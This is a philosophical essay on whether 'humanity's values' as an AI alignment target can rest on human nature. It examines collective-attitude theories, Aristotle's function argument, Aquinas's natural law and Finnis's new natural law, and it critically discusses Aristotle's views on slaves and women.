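# Human nature as the basis for humanity's values: Aristotelian naturalism, natural law and AI alignment

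## Values without anyone who holds them

The human-nature reading of "humanity's values" takes the phrase to mean what is good for humans as the kind of creature they are, regardless of what any person or group wants. Aristotle based an account of the good life on what is distinctive of human beings, and Thomas Aquinas worked a version of it into his theory of natural law, the doctrine that basic principles of action bind all humans by nature and that reason can discover them. Philippa Foot and other philosophers revived the idea in secular form in the twentieth century. Some recent writers on artificial intelligence have turned to it for an alignment target, which is whatever is supposed to guide an AI system, whether instructions, preferences, values or well-being.

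Basing humanity's values on human nature appeals to its supporters because of a puzzle about the phrase "humanity's values". Suppose an AI developer promises that its system will serve humanity's values. A critic replies that humanity has none. People have values, and perhaps churches, firms and states do too, but humanity has no mind, meetings or policy, so the developer has promised to follow something that does not exist. The developer could look for a sense in which humanity does hold values, or answer that the values it meant never needed a holder.

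### What it takes to hold a value

A person can think something valuable without valuing it. Someone may grant that birdwatching is a fine pursuit and still feel nothing when a developer drains a marsh where birds nest. Philosophers often start from Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. On that account, someone who values a friendship believes that it is worthwhile, is prone to joy, worry or grief over it, feels that those emotions are fitting, and counts facts about the friendship as reasons when deciding what to do. Philosophers argue about the details, including whether the belief is necessary, but everything on this list is a state of the person who values the friendship.

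A group has no nervous system, so if groups hold values, something else must make this possible. In *Joint Commitment*, Margaret Gilbert (2015) identifies it as a commitment that two or more people create together. In the basic case, each of them openly expresses readiness to enter the commitment, and it is common knowledge among them that everyone has done so. For example, Bob and Lily are jointly committed to dancing once Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says yes. Neither can then cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to demand that the other go through with it and to complain if the other wanders off.

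People can jointly commit to a belief or a value as well as to a dance. They commit to behaving together as a single believer or valuer would. Gilbert imagines Betty and Joe, who have a joint commitment to believe that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. When Joe announces that he is about to prove an important theorem, Betty must not look amazed, whatever she privately thinks. The commitment constrains the two people without creating a new centre of consciousness. Francesca De Vecchi (2015), in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, quotes an earlier essay in which Gilbert says that a group has a collective value when its members have a joint commitment to believe, as a body, that some item has that value.

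The other standard account emphasizes procedure. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, Christian List reserves the term "corporate attitudes" for those that a group holds as an agent in its own right. His theory with Philip Pettit defines an agent as any system that has goals and beliefs about its surroundings, and can pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A court or a company can qualify because its rules and committees turn its members' contributions into states that guide the group's actions. People who happen to be standing in Times Square at noon do not form an agent because they lack such procedures.

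Majority voting does not generally produce such states. Suppose three members of an ethics board vote on whether pig farming causes great suffering, on whether it is wrong to cause great suffering for food, and on the conjunction of the two claims. One member accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each claim passes by two to one, but the conjunction fails by two to one. The board would then accept each claim and reject their conjunction, even though every member is consistent. A board that has to act can avoid this by voting on the separate claims and accepting whatever follows from them. That procedure makes the conjunction the board's own view, although two of its three members reject it. List concludes that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, but that the group's attitude to a given proposition can't be reduced to the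 members' attitudes to that proposition.

### Why humanity does not qualify

The world's eight billion people have never expressed to one another a readiness to value anything as a body, and most of them will never hear of one another. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not such an exchange, because delegates of states adopted it and most people now alive were born later. Gilbert does allow for delegation, as when Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they will go and Tom agrees. But that delegation rests on an earlier joint commitment between the two of them, and humanity has never made such a commitment. Humanity also lacks a procedure of the kind that List and Pettit require. The United Nations has procedures, but they produce the positions of an organisation of states.

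Few philosophers dispute that humanity is not an agent. Stephanie Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, counts it among the large groups that all theorists agree are not agents. She takes a fairly generous criterion from Carol Rovane, on which a group is an agent once there is a commitment to arrive at consistent group-level beliefs and preferences, even if the group has not yet done so. Humanity lacks even this commitment. It could acquire one, which on this criterion would bring a new group agent into existence, so the denial applies only to how humans are now organised.

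Collins argues that humanity has abilities, such as the ability to make the Earth uninhabitable. No individual could do this alone, humanity would keep the ability if different people did the polluting, and the ability explains the outcome better than a list of everyone's separate powers does. But she thinks humanity cannot have obligations, because only something that can make decisions can bear an obligation, and humanity makes no decisions. Humanity seems unable to hold values for the same reason, since part of holding a value is letting it influence one's decisions.

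However, the critic's claim that humanity holds no values is too strong, since List recognises two other kinds of collective attitude that need no group agent. One is the aggregate attitude, a summary of what individuals think, such as a majority, an average or a median. Humanity can have aggregate attitudes, and a developer with a large enough survey could estimate them. But there is no fact about a group's aggregate attitude until someone has picked a rule for aggregating, and different rules can give different answers from the same replies. List also observes that an aggregate attitude is used mainly by whoever ascribes it. A developer that averages the world's opinions has therefore learned something about people, but the developer chose to take the average, and humanity did not adopt the result.

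A group has a common attitude when every member holds it, believes that every other member holds it, believes that every other member believes the same of the rest, and so on. Banknotes keep their worth through attitudes like this. This condition is very hard for humanity as a whole to meet. Infants don't hold any value with much content, and even if only adults count, one sincere dissenter is enough to prevent unanimity. People also misjudge each other's attitudes, so an apparent consensus can rest on error. List cites a survey finding that in 1968 most white American adults grossly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

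So the developer can either choose a statistic to summarize people's values or rely on unanimous agreement, which probably does not exist, and neither is a commitment that humanity has made.

### The oak's roots

Foot used the example of an oak to argue that moral goodness in humans is the same kind of goodness as that found in other living things. Deep roots are good in an oak because it is tall and heavy, and shallow roots would make it liable to fall in a gale. Wide, shallow roots are not a defect in a cactus, which lives by catching brief rain near the surface. The standard comes from the kind of plant. Oaks do not value their roots, either individually or collectively. A botanist who says that an oak's roots are poor is not reporting anyone's attitude, and could be mistaken.

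On the human-nature reading, "humanity's values" are what is good for humans, given what they are like and how they live. If friendship is good for humans in this sense, it would remain so even if people everywhere came to prefer solitude. The critic may therefore be right that humanity has no mind, without this undermining the reading. What is good for humans is distinct from what humanity holds, much as a patient's health is distinct from the patient's wishes.

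Calling both of them "values" blurs some important differences. People can give up a value they hold, as when the two dancers agree to stop or a board rescinds its policy, but they can't change what is good for humans by agreement. Holders who disagree can bargain or vote, whereas disagreement about what is good for humans calls for inquiry, in which the majority may be wrong. The largest difference is in what a developer claims about itself. A developer that says "We follow your values" appears to defer to the people it addresses, and invites them to check the system against what they think. If it says "We do what is good for you", it is claiming knowledge, and the claim can be true even when nearly everyone objects to the system. A developer that says the first but means the second is claiming a mandate that nobody gave it.

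Some philosophers would resist defining values by who holds them. De Vecchi objects that Gilbert's account treats a value as merely one more thing that people may have a joint commitment to believe in, and so doesn't explain what values themselves are. She prefers the view of the German philosopher Max Scheler, for whom values are qualities that exist independently of anyone's attitudes and that people grasp through a special kind of feeling. His view is a precedent for values without holders. The human-nature reading also treats values as independent of attitudes, but it adds that they depend on the kind of living thing, as the roots that suit a cactus would topple an oak. "Goods" is the plainer word for what depends on a thing's kind in this way.

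### Three meanings of "human nature"

The argument now depends on what "the kind of creature they are" means, and people use "human nature" in at least three ways. It can mean what most humans are like, the features of humans that evolution explains, or a standard by which a human life goes well or badly. The term "species-typical" is ambiguous in the same way.

If "humans are aggressive" is a claim about what is common, it can be tested by counting how many people act aggressively. Most toddlers hit and grab, most adults sometimes lose their temper, and very few ever kill anyone. These counts might differ in another century or under different policing.

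The same sentence can also be read as a claim about evolutionary causes. It might then mean that ancestors who were ready to fight over food or mates when the odds were good left more descendants than those who were not, and that people today inherit that readiness. This could be true even if most citizens of a peaceful country hardly ever display it. Conversely, nearly every adult in many countries can read, but writing is only about five thousand years old, which is far too recent for natural selection to have produced reading as such.

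A claim about the standard for a good human life would have to specify how much aggression, and what kind, belongs in one. A man who beats his children falls short of any plausible standard, even if all his neighbours do the same and his ancestors gained by it. Someone who cannot feel angry when a friend is humiliated may also be missing something, even if they are easy to live with.

Of the three meanings of "human nature", only the standard bears directly on what is good for humans. The fact that a trait is common, or that it once helped people leave descendants, does not show whether anyone is better off for having it. But surveys and biology can investigate only the other two meanings, so it is always tempting to move straight from evidence about what is common or evolved to a conclusion about what is good. A defender of the human-nature reading has to explain where the standard comes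 from and how the evidence bears on it.

### Two tests

The reading must pass two tests to give an AI system something to aim at. First, it must yield definite content without relying on what groups think. Suppose a nineteen-year-old asks an AI system whether to leave university and nurse a sick father. It is true that knowledge and family are both good for humans, but this does not help much. If the system then decides by what most cultures would advise, it has returned to aggregate attitudes, and someone must again choose the rule for combining them. The reading need not rank every pair of options to pass. It would be enough to rule out some options and rank some clearly above others, on grounds that do not reduce to what people think.

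The other test is whether a reading treats people who differ from the norm acceptably. Some people are born deaf, some never want sex or children, and some are happiest living alone. A reading fails if it rates these lives as worse merely because they are unusual, or if it would have an AI system nudge these people toward the usual pattern for that reason alone. It may still count some conditions as bad for the people who have them, as chronic pain surely is, if it can explain why.

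It is hard for a claim about human nature to pass both tests. "Humans need other humans" is true of nearly everyone but settles very little. "Humans flourish by marrying and raising children" would settle a good deal, but it implies that contented nuns are not flourishing.

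## Aristotle's function argument and Aquinas's natural law

Aristotle's attempt to derive a standard for human lives from what humans are became the model for most later attempts. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, he looks for the end for whose sake people do everything else. Nearly everyone calls this end happiness. The Greek word, *eudaimonia*, means living and doing well more than feeling pleased. But people disagree about what happiness is, and the same man will say it is health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. Aristotle concedes that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude. To say something more definite, he asks what the function (*ergon*) of a human being is. *Ergon* can mean a thing's work or its characteristic activity.

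His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. Their function is neither nutrition and growth, which plants share, nor perception, which other animals share.
4. What remains is the activity of reason, including the activity of desires that can listen to reason.
5. To perform an activity well is to perform it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.
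6. So the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue.

Aristotle illustrates the first premise with a lyre-player, whose function is to play the lyre and who is a good lyre-player if he plays it well. He adds to the conclusion that the activity must fill a complete life, because one day does not make a person happy, just as one swallow does not make a summer.

None of these premises is about what anyone wants or approves of. Aristotle then compares his conclusion with common opinion, because he thinks the facts will agree with a true view. But he treats these opinions as evidence about the human good and does not think they determine it. The argument therefore has the form that the human-nature reading of "humanity's values" requires.

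### Does a human being have a function?

Aristotle supports the second premise mostly with rhetorical questions. He asks whether human beings could lack a function when carpenters and tanners have one, and whether the whole person could lack one when eyes, hands and feet each have one. Neither comparison proves much. Carpenters have a function because other people want things made of wood, and a person can stop being a carpenter but can't stop being human. The second comparison is weak because a whole can lack what its parts have. Cagnoli Fiecconi's *Elements of biology in Aristotle's political science* gives the example of a house that has a wooden roof but isn't made of wood.

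She thinks that the step from parts to whole is safer with living things. An eye helps an animal recognise food or a mate, so explaining what the eye is for requires some account of the animal's life. Aristotle makes this inference explicitly in *Parts of Animals*, although in the *Ethics* he only points to the likeness between part and whole. The passage in *Parts of Animals* is evidence against the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's early claim that Aristotle's biological works never assign a function to a whole creature, because the point of assigning one is to show what a part contributes to the whole. *Sobre la explicación teleológica en Aristóteles* (Furlan 2018) discusses this claim at length. "Never" seems too strong, but Nussbaum had noticed a real difficulty, since it is not obvious what an animal's whole life contributes to.

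Knoll (2022), in *Teleology in Aristotle's Practical Philosophy*, reads the human function as a task within a natural hierarchy. He takes literally the passage of the *Politics* where plants exist for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of humans. If he is right about Aristotle, a modern reader who rejects this hierarchy loses part of the support for the second premise. Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, defends a less demanding reading, in which a thing's function is how it does what it does, with no further purpose implied. Human beings do things by making rational choices. The second premise then requires only that humans have a characteristic way of living, which is hard to deny.

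This makes the second premise easier to accept, but the argument then depends more on the first. A good knife cuts well, but being sharp doesn't benefit the knife, and a superb lyre-player may be miserable. Something can be good of its kind without this being good *for* it, and the human-nature reading is about what is good for humans. Korsgaard replies that happiness consists in rational choice and doesn't just result from it, because a rational action expresses the agent's own conception of what is worth doing for the sake of what. *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature* (Korsgaard 2020) makes a related point about animals in general, which is that an animal has states that track how well she is functioning and let her pursue functioning well. A knife has no such states. The reply closes much of the gap between being a good human and having a life that is good for oneself, but someone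 can choose well throughout a life of pain and bad luck. Aristotle himself says that nobody would call a virtuous man happy amid the greatest misfortunes, except to defend a thesis at all costs.

### Why should what is distinctive be what is good?

Aristotle sets aside growth and perception because other living things share them. This looks like a bad general method. Only humans forge banknotes, so being peculiar to humans does not make an activity good. Sight and health are good for humans even though horses have them too. What is distinctive of humans also depends on what else exists. If astronomers discovered rational creatures on another planet, reason would no longer be peculiar to humans, but it would be very strange if the discovery changed the human good.

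On Cagnoli Fiecconi's plausible reading, Aristotle considers only three candidates because he has in mind the classification of living things in *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul. By "soul" he means whatever makes a living thing alive. Plants feed and reproduce, animals also perceive, and humans also understand. Aristotle was choosing among the activities that define these basic kinds of life, so banknote forgery was never a candidate. One can add that reason alters the rest of a human life. A person who skips lunch may be fasting, saving money or refusing to eat with an enemy, and a horse can do none of these. If reason matters because it organises human life in this way, it would still matter after the astronomers' discovery.

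The forger remains a problem because he may reason very skilfully. The fifth premise excludes him only if honesty is one of the excellences of reason, and the argument does not show that it is. Aristotle describes the virtues elsewhere in the *Ethics*, where he says that his lectures will help only people who already have good habits. He also warns them to expect conclusions that are true only for the most part, since wealth has ruined some men and courage has ruined others. Scholars disagree even about the broad shape of the best life. Some think that Aristotle identifies it with contemplation alone, while Knoll argues that it must include politics, because Aristotle believed that nature gave humans speech so that they could discuss what is advantageous and just. The nineteen-year-old with the sick father would learn from the function argument only that the decision should be a reasonable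 one.

Nussbaum gave a different explanation of why Aristotle brings human nature into ethics. According to Furlan, Nussbaum thinks people need to justify their lives to one another, and do so by presenting their actions as good for the kind of being they all are. This is an attractive picture of moral argument, but it is a problem for anyone who wants values that don't depend on someone holding them. If a conception of human life has authority because fellow citizens can come to share it, the standard depends on their attitudes.

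### Aquinas's precepts

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican friar, adopted much of Aristotle's ethics and supplied more of the missing content. His main discussion is question 94, *The Natural Law*, in the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*.

Aquinas compares practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, with theoretical reasoning. Theoretical reasoning rests on the principle that one must not affirm and deny the same thing at once. The first principle of practical reasoning is that good ought to be done and pursued, and evil avoided. Aquinas bases this on the idea that every agent acts for some end and that an end has the character of a good. *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) suggests reading this principle as a condition for an action to be intelligible. Even a robber wants the money for something he regards as worth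 having. The first principle therefore cannot by itself distinguish robbery from honest work, so Aquinas needs some account of which things are good.

Aquinas bases the precepts of natural law on natural human inclinations, which he arranges in three levels. Like everything else that exists, humans tend to preserve themselves, so whatever protects human life belongs to the natural law. Like other animals, they mate and bring up their young. As rational beings, they are also inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society, so they should avoid ignorance and not offend the people they live among. Aquinas includes what humans share with plants and animals, which Aristotle had set aside to find the human function, so he doesn't need to explain why only distinctive things should be good.

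For Aquinas, an inclination is more than a craving. He considers the objection that some people are drawn to pleasure and others to honours, and replies that reason must direct all the inclinations. So the inclinations alone do not determine which goods belong on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people seem to pursue power and prestige at least as naturally as knowledge, yet natural law theorists leave power and prestige off their lists of goods. Scholars have long disputed whether Aquinas derives his precepts from facts about human nature, and the answer affects how he could justify leaving power out.

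For Aquinas, what is good for a being is what perfects it, given its nature. Anyone with a human nature therefore has reason to pursue the human goods, and the precepts bind people without any vote or agreement. Repealing the precept to avoid ignorance, for example, would not make ignorance good for people. Aquinas also thinks that everyone knows the basic precepts, since people show an implicit grasp of them in what they pursue. A woman who feeds her children and wonders why the crops failed already treats life and knowledge as good, even if she has never put this into words.

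Aquinas's natural law does have a lawgiver, however. He defines law as a rule laid down by someone who has care of a community, and he regards natural law as the human share in God's plan for the universe. In his view, its precepts come from God, though they don't depend on any human holding them as values. The encyclopedia concludes that an atheist or an agnostic cannot accept the full theory. They can still agree with Aquinas that friendship and knowledge are good for humans, but they lack his explanation of why someone who disregards these goods is breaking a law and not just being foolish.

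### How Aquinas explains moral disagreement

Aquinas contrasts ethics with geometry to explain why customs differ so much if everyone knows the natural law. The angles of a triangle add up to two right angles for everyone, including people who have never learned this. In practical matters, he thinks only the general principles hold everywhere and are known to all. The more detailed conclusions hold in most cases, and people can be mistaken about them even where they hold.

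Aquinas gives the example of a deposit. Everyone should act in accordance with reason, and it follows that someone looking after another person's property should return it on request. This is usually true, but if the owner wants it back in order to harm your country, returning it would be unreasonable. Adding conditions, such as that the deposit should be returned with certain precautions, does not rescue the rule, because each new condition adds more ways for it to fail. Plato had used a similar case in the *Republic*, where a man lends someone his weapons and asks for them back after going mad. Alfred Freddoso, who translated Aquinas, comments in notes on the *Treatise on Law* that everybody knows the general rule about borrowed things, but that recognising the exceptions takes practical wisdom, which people acquire partly by living well.

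Two people may thus act differently and both be right, if one owner is harmless and the other is a traitor. Aquinas explains other disagreements as mistakes. Passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition can distort someone's reason, and depraved customs or bad arguments can erase the detailed precepts from people's hearts, although nothing can entirely erase the general ones. He cites Julius Caesar as reporting that the Germans did not consider banditry wrong, but Caesar claimed only that raids outside the raiders' own state carried no disgrace. Perhaps the Germans shared the Romans' view of theft and disagreed about whose property counted, which would fit Aquinas's theory rather well.

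This account allows a precept to be true even where many people reject it, as the human-nature reading must. It also has more content than the function argument, since Aquinas held that some acts, including killing the innocent and lying, are always wrong. (He included sex between men among them, which is now the most contested application of his theory.) But he can explain too much, because he can attribute any agreement between peoples to their knowledge of the natural law and any disagreement to corrupt customs. To avoid arguing in a circle, he needs a way to recognise corruption without assuming the disputed precept. Freddoso's remark about practical wisdom doesn't supply one, because an outsider must already know what living well is to tell which people have lived well enough to be wise.

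### Natural slaves and women

Slavery is a case where custom and natural law might conflict. Aquinas considers an old saying that equal liberty belongs to natural law, and replies that it does so only in the sense that nakedness does. Humans invented clothes, which nature did not provide, and human reason likewise introduced servitude because it was useful. Aquinas therefore does not condemn slavery here, though his argument does not imply that anyone is a slave by nature.

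Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature. In the *Politics*, he describes a natural slave as someone who can follow another person's reasoning but does not possess reason himself. He thinks such a person is better off with a master, as tame animals are better off under human rule. He sorts the members of a household by their power to deliberate. Slaves lack it, children have it in an immature form, and women have it, but "without authority". He holds that men are by nature superior to women and should rule them. He thinks that even their virtues differ, so that a man shows courage in commanding and a woman in obeying. Some of his contemporaries held that slavery was contrary to nature and therefore unjust, and he set out to answer them.

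The claim that natural slaves cannot reason, if taken literally, would have conflicted with what Aristotle knew. He thought that most non-Greeks were natural slaves, yet he credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics and respected Babylonian astronomy. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, therefore interprets the defect more narrowly. A natural slave can be a gifted engineer and can understand what is noble, but he cannot bring all his moral considerations together in deciding how to live. Aristotle attributed the defect to climate. He thought that the cold made Europeans spirited but unintelligent, that Asians were intelligent but lacked spirit, and that the Greeks, who lived in between, had both qualities.

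For Aristotle, happiness requires virtuous choice, so natural slaves cannot achieve it, and on Heath's reading most human beings are natural slaves. This is a severe problem for the function argument, which was meant to describe the human good but arrives at one that most humans could not attain. It is the first serious failure of the human-nature reading to account for human variation, and defenders of that reading have to explain where Aristotle went wrong.

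### Bad facts or a bad method?

One answer is that he was wrong about the facts. Non-Greeks and women can deliberate about their lives as well as Greek men can, and climate does not determine who should rule. Once these errors are corrected, the function argument seems to support equality. If the human good is to live by one's own reason, slavery deprives people of something central to it. Heath suggests that ordinary psychological biases helped make the theory credible to Aristotle. He cites an experiment in which people judged one another's abilities by their place in a hierarchy, even though they knew the places were random. A Greek who saw slaves taking orders all day could easily have concluded that they were incapable of anything else. Cagnoli Fiecconi adds that Aristotle never explicitly uses his biology to justify the sexism and racism of his ethical and political works, although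 his biology has the same prejudices. If he never based those prejudices on his biology, someone can reject them and still accept his ethics.

The other answer is that the method is at fault. Knoll shows that Aristotle explains the rule of men over women, and of masters over slaves, with the same kind of teleology he applies to teeth and roots: nature makes things for a purpose, and the better should govern the worse. According to Heath, Aristotle thought that citizens needed leisure to cultivate virtue, and that they could have it only if others did the work. Enslaving people who were free by nature would be unjust, so if nature does nothing in vain and some humans have the capacity for happiness, natural slaves must exist. Aristotle did allow that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. He reasoned similarly about women. He called being female a "natural impairment",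 but argued that it was still better for the sexes to be separate because this kept the superior principle apart from the inferior one. Someone who asks what each group of people is for will tend to conclude that low-status people exist to serve high-status people.

Modern defenders can give up this part of the method. On Korsgaard's reading of "function", nobody exists for the sake of anyone else. But it is harder to give up Aristotle's advice to look for nature's intentions in things that are in their natural condition, not in corrupted ones. He also admits that nature often misses its aim, so that some slaves have the souls of free men. He could therefore count any wise slave as one of nature's failures instead of as a reason to doubt his theory. Aquinas can use the same defence when he attributes dissent to corrupt habits. Any standard that allows exceptions needs some limit on how many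 it can allow, and neither philosopher gives one.

False beliefs therefore explain why Aristotle excluded most of humanity from the full human good, and his method explains why the evidence did so little to correct him. Correcting those beliefs would still leave some people excluded. Adriel Trott argues that dividing the rational from the merely natural has served to deny political rights to people who supposedly are not rational. She looks to Aristotle for a view of humans as animals that use reason, which would avoid this division. Yet a man with a severe brain injury may really be unable to deliberate about his life. If the human good is simply excellent rational activity, hardly any of it is open to him. Aquinas's longer list of human goods leaves more open to him, since it includes staying alive and living among other people.

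## Natural law after the is–ought gap: Grisez, Finnis and Nussbaum

Two later arguments threaten any attempt to find a standard for human lives in human nature. David Hume published one of them in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1740. He noticed that writers on morality start by describing God or human affairs and then tell people what they ought to do, without explaining how a description can lead to such a conclusion.

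Suppose someone argues that human beings live in groups, so a contented hermit ought to move to a village. The conclusion follows only if people ought to live as human beings generally do. That extra premise already contains an "ought", and it is doubtful, because human beings generally favour their relatives but a judge ought not to. Paterson, in *Aquinas, Finnis and Non-naturalism*, treats the is–ought gap as a point of logic: a valid argument cannot have an "ought" in its conclusion if none of its premises has one. More biological facts therefore cannot close the gap on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not refute natural law, but natural lawyers do need bridging premises that connect human nature with human goods, and must explain how anyone knows them.

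The simplest way to close the is–ought gap would be to define "good" as "characteristic of human life". Facts about human nature would then settle what is good. G. E. Moore's open question argument, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), was meant to rule out such definitions. Jealousy, for example, is characteristic of human life. If the definition were right, asking whether jealousy is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is married. But it is a real question, and someone who answers "no" has not misunderstood the word "good". Moore thought every definition of goodness in natural terms would fail in this way.

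He proved less than he hoped. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and it was. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, so the human good might turn out to be some natural feature even though "good" does not mean that. But chemists had evidence about water, and it is hard to say what the corresponding evidence about goodness would be. (Foot later answered Hume differently, by arguing that some descriptions of living things already evaluate them.)

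### Practical reason's own starting points

In *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, the American philosopher Germain Grisez (1965) accepted Hume's point and argued that Aquinas had already respected it. He attacked a common version of natural law in which people find the command "Do good and avoid evil" in their conscience, compare each kind of action with human nature to see whether it fits, and deduce prohibitions from the results. Hume's objection defeats this version, and bringing in God does not repair it. If God punishes thieves, then stealing is dangerous. To conclude that nobody ought to steal, one must add that people ought to avoid terrible consequences.

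On Grisez's reading, Aquinas did not deduce the basic precepts from anything. People deciding what to do try to make the world fit their plans, rather than fit their beliefs to the world as they do when thinking about what is the case. This practical thinking has its own first principles, which Grisez calls self-evident. He means that nothing more basic proves them, and that people who understand them can recognise this. He does not mean that they are true by definition, as "stealing is wrong" is true if "stealing" means taking something unjustly.

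In this account, people still learn what they could aim at from their natural inclinations. Nobody could learn to enjoy geometry without some curiosity, and no society could shape a child who had no aptitude for living with others. But someone who has wondered about a thing and found the answer simply sees that knowing is worthwhile. "Knowledge is to be pursued" does not follow from "humans are curious", so evidence that curiosity evolved because it helped foragers find food would neither strengthen nor weaken that insight.

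### Finnis's seven goods

John Finnis, a legal philosopher at Oxford, developed Grisez's reading into a full theory in 1980, and their approach became known as new natural law. Finnis lists seven basic goods, which are ends worth pursuing for their own sake:

- **Life**, which includes health and freedom from the pain that goes with injury or illness.
- **Knowledge**, when people want it for its own sake and not just for its uses.
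- **Play**, or activity that people enjoy without any further point.
- **Aesthetic experience**, whether of a song or a landscape.
- **Sociability**, which ranges from minimal peace between people to close friendship.
- **Practical reasonableness**, the use of one's own intelligence to shape one's actions and character.
- **Religion**, by which he means a concern with whether the universe and human freedom have some higher source. An atheist who thinks hard about this question shares in the good.

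Finnis thinks that every other worthwhile aim is a way of pursuing some of these seven basic goods. The goods are not yet moral requirements. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) explains that they are starting points for deliberation, and that morality requires people to choose reasonably among the options they open up. For example, a man who plays cards while his children go hungry is pursuing a real good, play, in an unreasonable way.

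Finnis, like other natural lawyers, leaves power and cruelty off his list of basic goods. This is consistent because he never derived the goods from urges. He thinks cruelty needs a special explanation, such as a distorted wish for freedom, whereas curiosity makes sense without one. This is plausible for cruelty but less convincing for power, because many ambitious people find the wish for power intelligible without a special explanation.

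Finnis has a further argument about knowledge. Suppose a sceptic seriously asserts that knowledge is not worth having. By contributing this claim to a discussion, she implies that it is worth saying because it is true. This commits her to thinking that truth is worth pursuing, which she denied. Finnis concludes that nobody can coherently assert the sceptical view, though he grants that this does not directly prove that knowledge is good.

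*Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* argues that Finnis fails to show even that the pursuit of truth is self-evidently good. One difficulty is that the sceptic may have a practical purpose in stating her view. If she wants her brother to stop memorising train timetables and look for a job, and so tells him that knowledge is worthless in itself, she is committed only to the usefulness of this particular truth and can consistently deny that truth is worth having for its own sake. In any case, Finnis does not claim that his argument works for the other six goods, since nobody has to play in order to deny that play is good. For those he relies on self-evidence alone.

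Appeals to self-evidence have not produced a stable list of basic goods. In 1980 Finnis considered making procreation a separate good but included it under life. By 1996, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he had added a distinct "marital good". In *On Not Saying More Than We Know* (2020), a philosopher who once defended a version of new natural law recalls giving it up by 2009, along with all systematic moral theory. These changes of view don't show that the approach is wrong, since self-evident truths can be hard to put into words, but they make a confident appeal to self-evidence less persuasive.

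### Goods without a common measure

Finnis argues that none of the seven goods is merely a form of another or a means to it, and that each can reasonably seem the most important. Life matters most to someone who is drowning, but a mathematician absorbed in a proof may think of staying alive as merely what makes proofs possible. Finnis concludes that the goods have no objective ranking and no common measure, and he compares adding them up to adding the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book.

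The argument from attention is weak. A toothache can fill someone's mind completely without being as important as a famine. Finnis's better argument is that it is hard to say what the common measure would be. He rejects pleasure, the obvious candidate, using Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people would not plug in for life, because they want to have friends and make discoveries, not merely to feel as if they did.

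If Finnis is right that goods have no common measure, nobody can calculate which action produces the most good overall. He also uses this claim to defend absolute prohibitions. On his view, killing one innocent person to save several hostages would make sense only if the lives saved outweighed the life taken, which they cannot. But without a common measure, no comparison can show that refusing to kill is better either. Finnis therefore also needs the claim that attacking a good is worse than failing to protect it. He does distinguish the two, since he accepts that a scholar may fail to save lives she could have saved as a doctor. The distinction may be sound, but it does not follow from the lack of a common measure.

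Some options can still be compared. A drug that cures a disease and relieves its pain is better than one that only relieves the pain, and if some harm is unavoidable, wounding is better than killing. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some options above others and leaves some pairs unranked. Some recent writers have proposed such orderings as targets for AI. Finnis thinks that someone can reasonably devote a life to scholarship, and can also reasonably give up a career to nurse a sick spouse. He would presumably accept either choice from the nineteen-year-old who may leave university to nurse a sick father, but would forbid the student to lie to the father about it. The student gets more guidance from this than from the function argument, and the guidance does not depend on what most cultures would advise.

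### Natural law without nature?

Traditional followers of Aquinas objected that Grisez and Finnis had taken nature out of natural law. McInerny (1980), in *The Principles of Natural Law*, thought they were too anxious about deriving values from facts. If Joe weighs 250 pounds, people readily conclude that he ought to diet. They assume that being overweight is unhealthy, and McInerny doubts that this assumption can be neatly classed as either a fact or a value.

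The example shows only that people seldom bother to state the bridging premise, not that they can do without it. Finnis already counts health as part of the basic good of life, so the remaining dispute is about how people know that health is good. McInerny has a stronger case when he complains that Grisez and Finnis make knowledge of the world look irrelevant to practical reason. Nobody could decide what Joe should eat without knowing a good deal about human bodies.

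McInerny also objects to the claim that the basic goods are equal. Aristotle and Aquinas both ranked them and put contemplation highest. Finnis dismissed Aquinas's three levels of inclinations as "an irrelevant schematization" and feared that a ranking would let people sacrifice lower goods to higher ones. McInerny replies that a good can rank below another and still be worth having for its own sake. This seems right, since a parent can think a child's life matters more than the child's games without regarding the games as merely a means to staying alive.

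Paterson thinks the traditionalists are right about Aquinas, who treated practical reason as an extension of the same intellect that knows facts. Aquinas condemned some sexual acts because they conflicted with what he took to be the natural purpose of the organs, which is hard to reconcile with an ethics that deduces nothing from nature. But Paterson thinks Finnis is right about ethics, whatever Aquinas believed. He therefore wants Finnis to say more about what the basic goods are. The theologian Jean Porter had complained that they resemble Plato's Forms, existing mysteriously on their own. Finnis's defenders answered that the goods are intrinsic to human beings and that practical reason grasps them directly. Paterson finds this inadequate because it describes how people know the goods but not what kind of thing the goods are.

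### Would a different creature have different goods?

Finnis accepts that if human nature were different, human duties would be too. But he denies that people must study human nature before they can know what is good. As he sees it, they come to understand human capacities partly by grasping that friendship and knowledge are worth pursuing. Human nature could then explain why these things are good without being people's evidence that they are good. Similarly, chemistry explains why bread is nourishing, but people who know no chemistry can still know that it is.

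So a different creature could have different basic goods. Friendship, for example, might not be good for intelligent beings that grow from spores, never meet their parents and find all company irritating. Knowledge and practical reasonableness presumably would still be good for them, because any being that deliberates can ask questions and try to put its life in order. Much of Finnis's list thus seems to apply to rational beings in general. The remaining goods are species-typical in the standard-setting sense, since Finnis insists that even a universal or deeply rooted human desire does not prove that its object is good.

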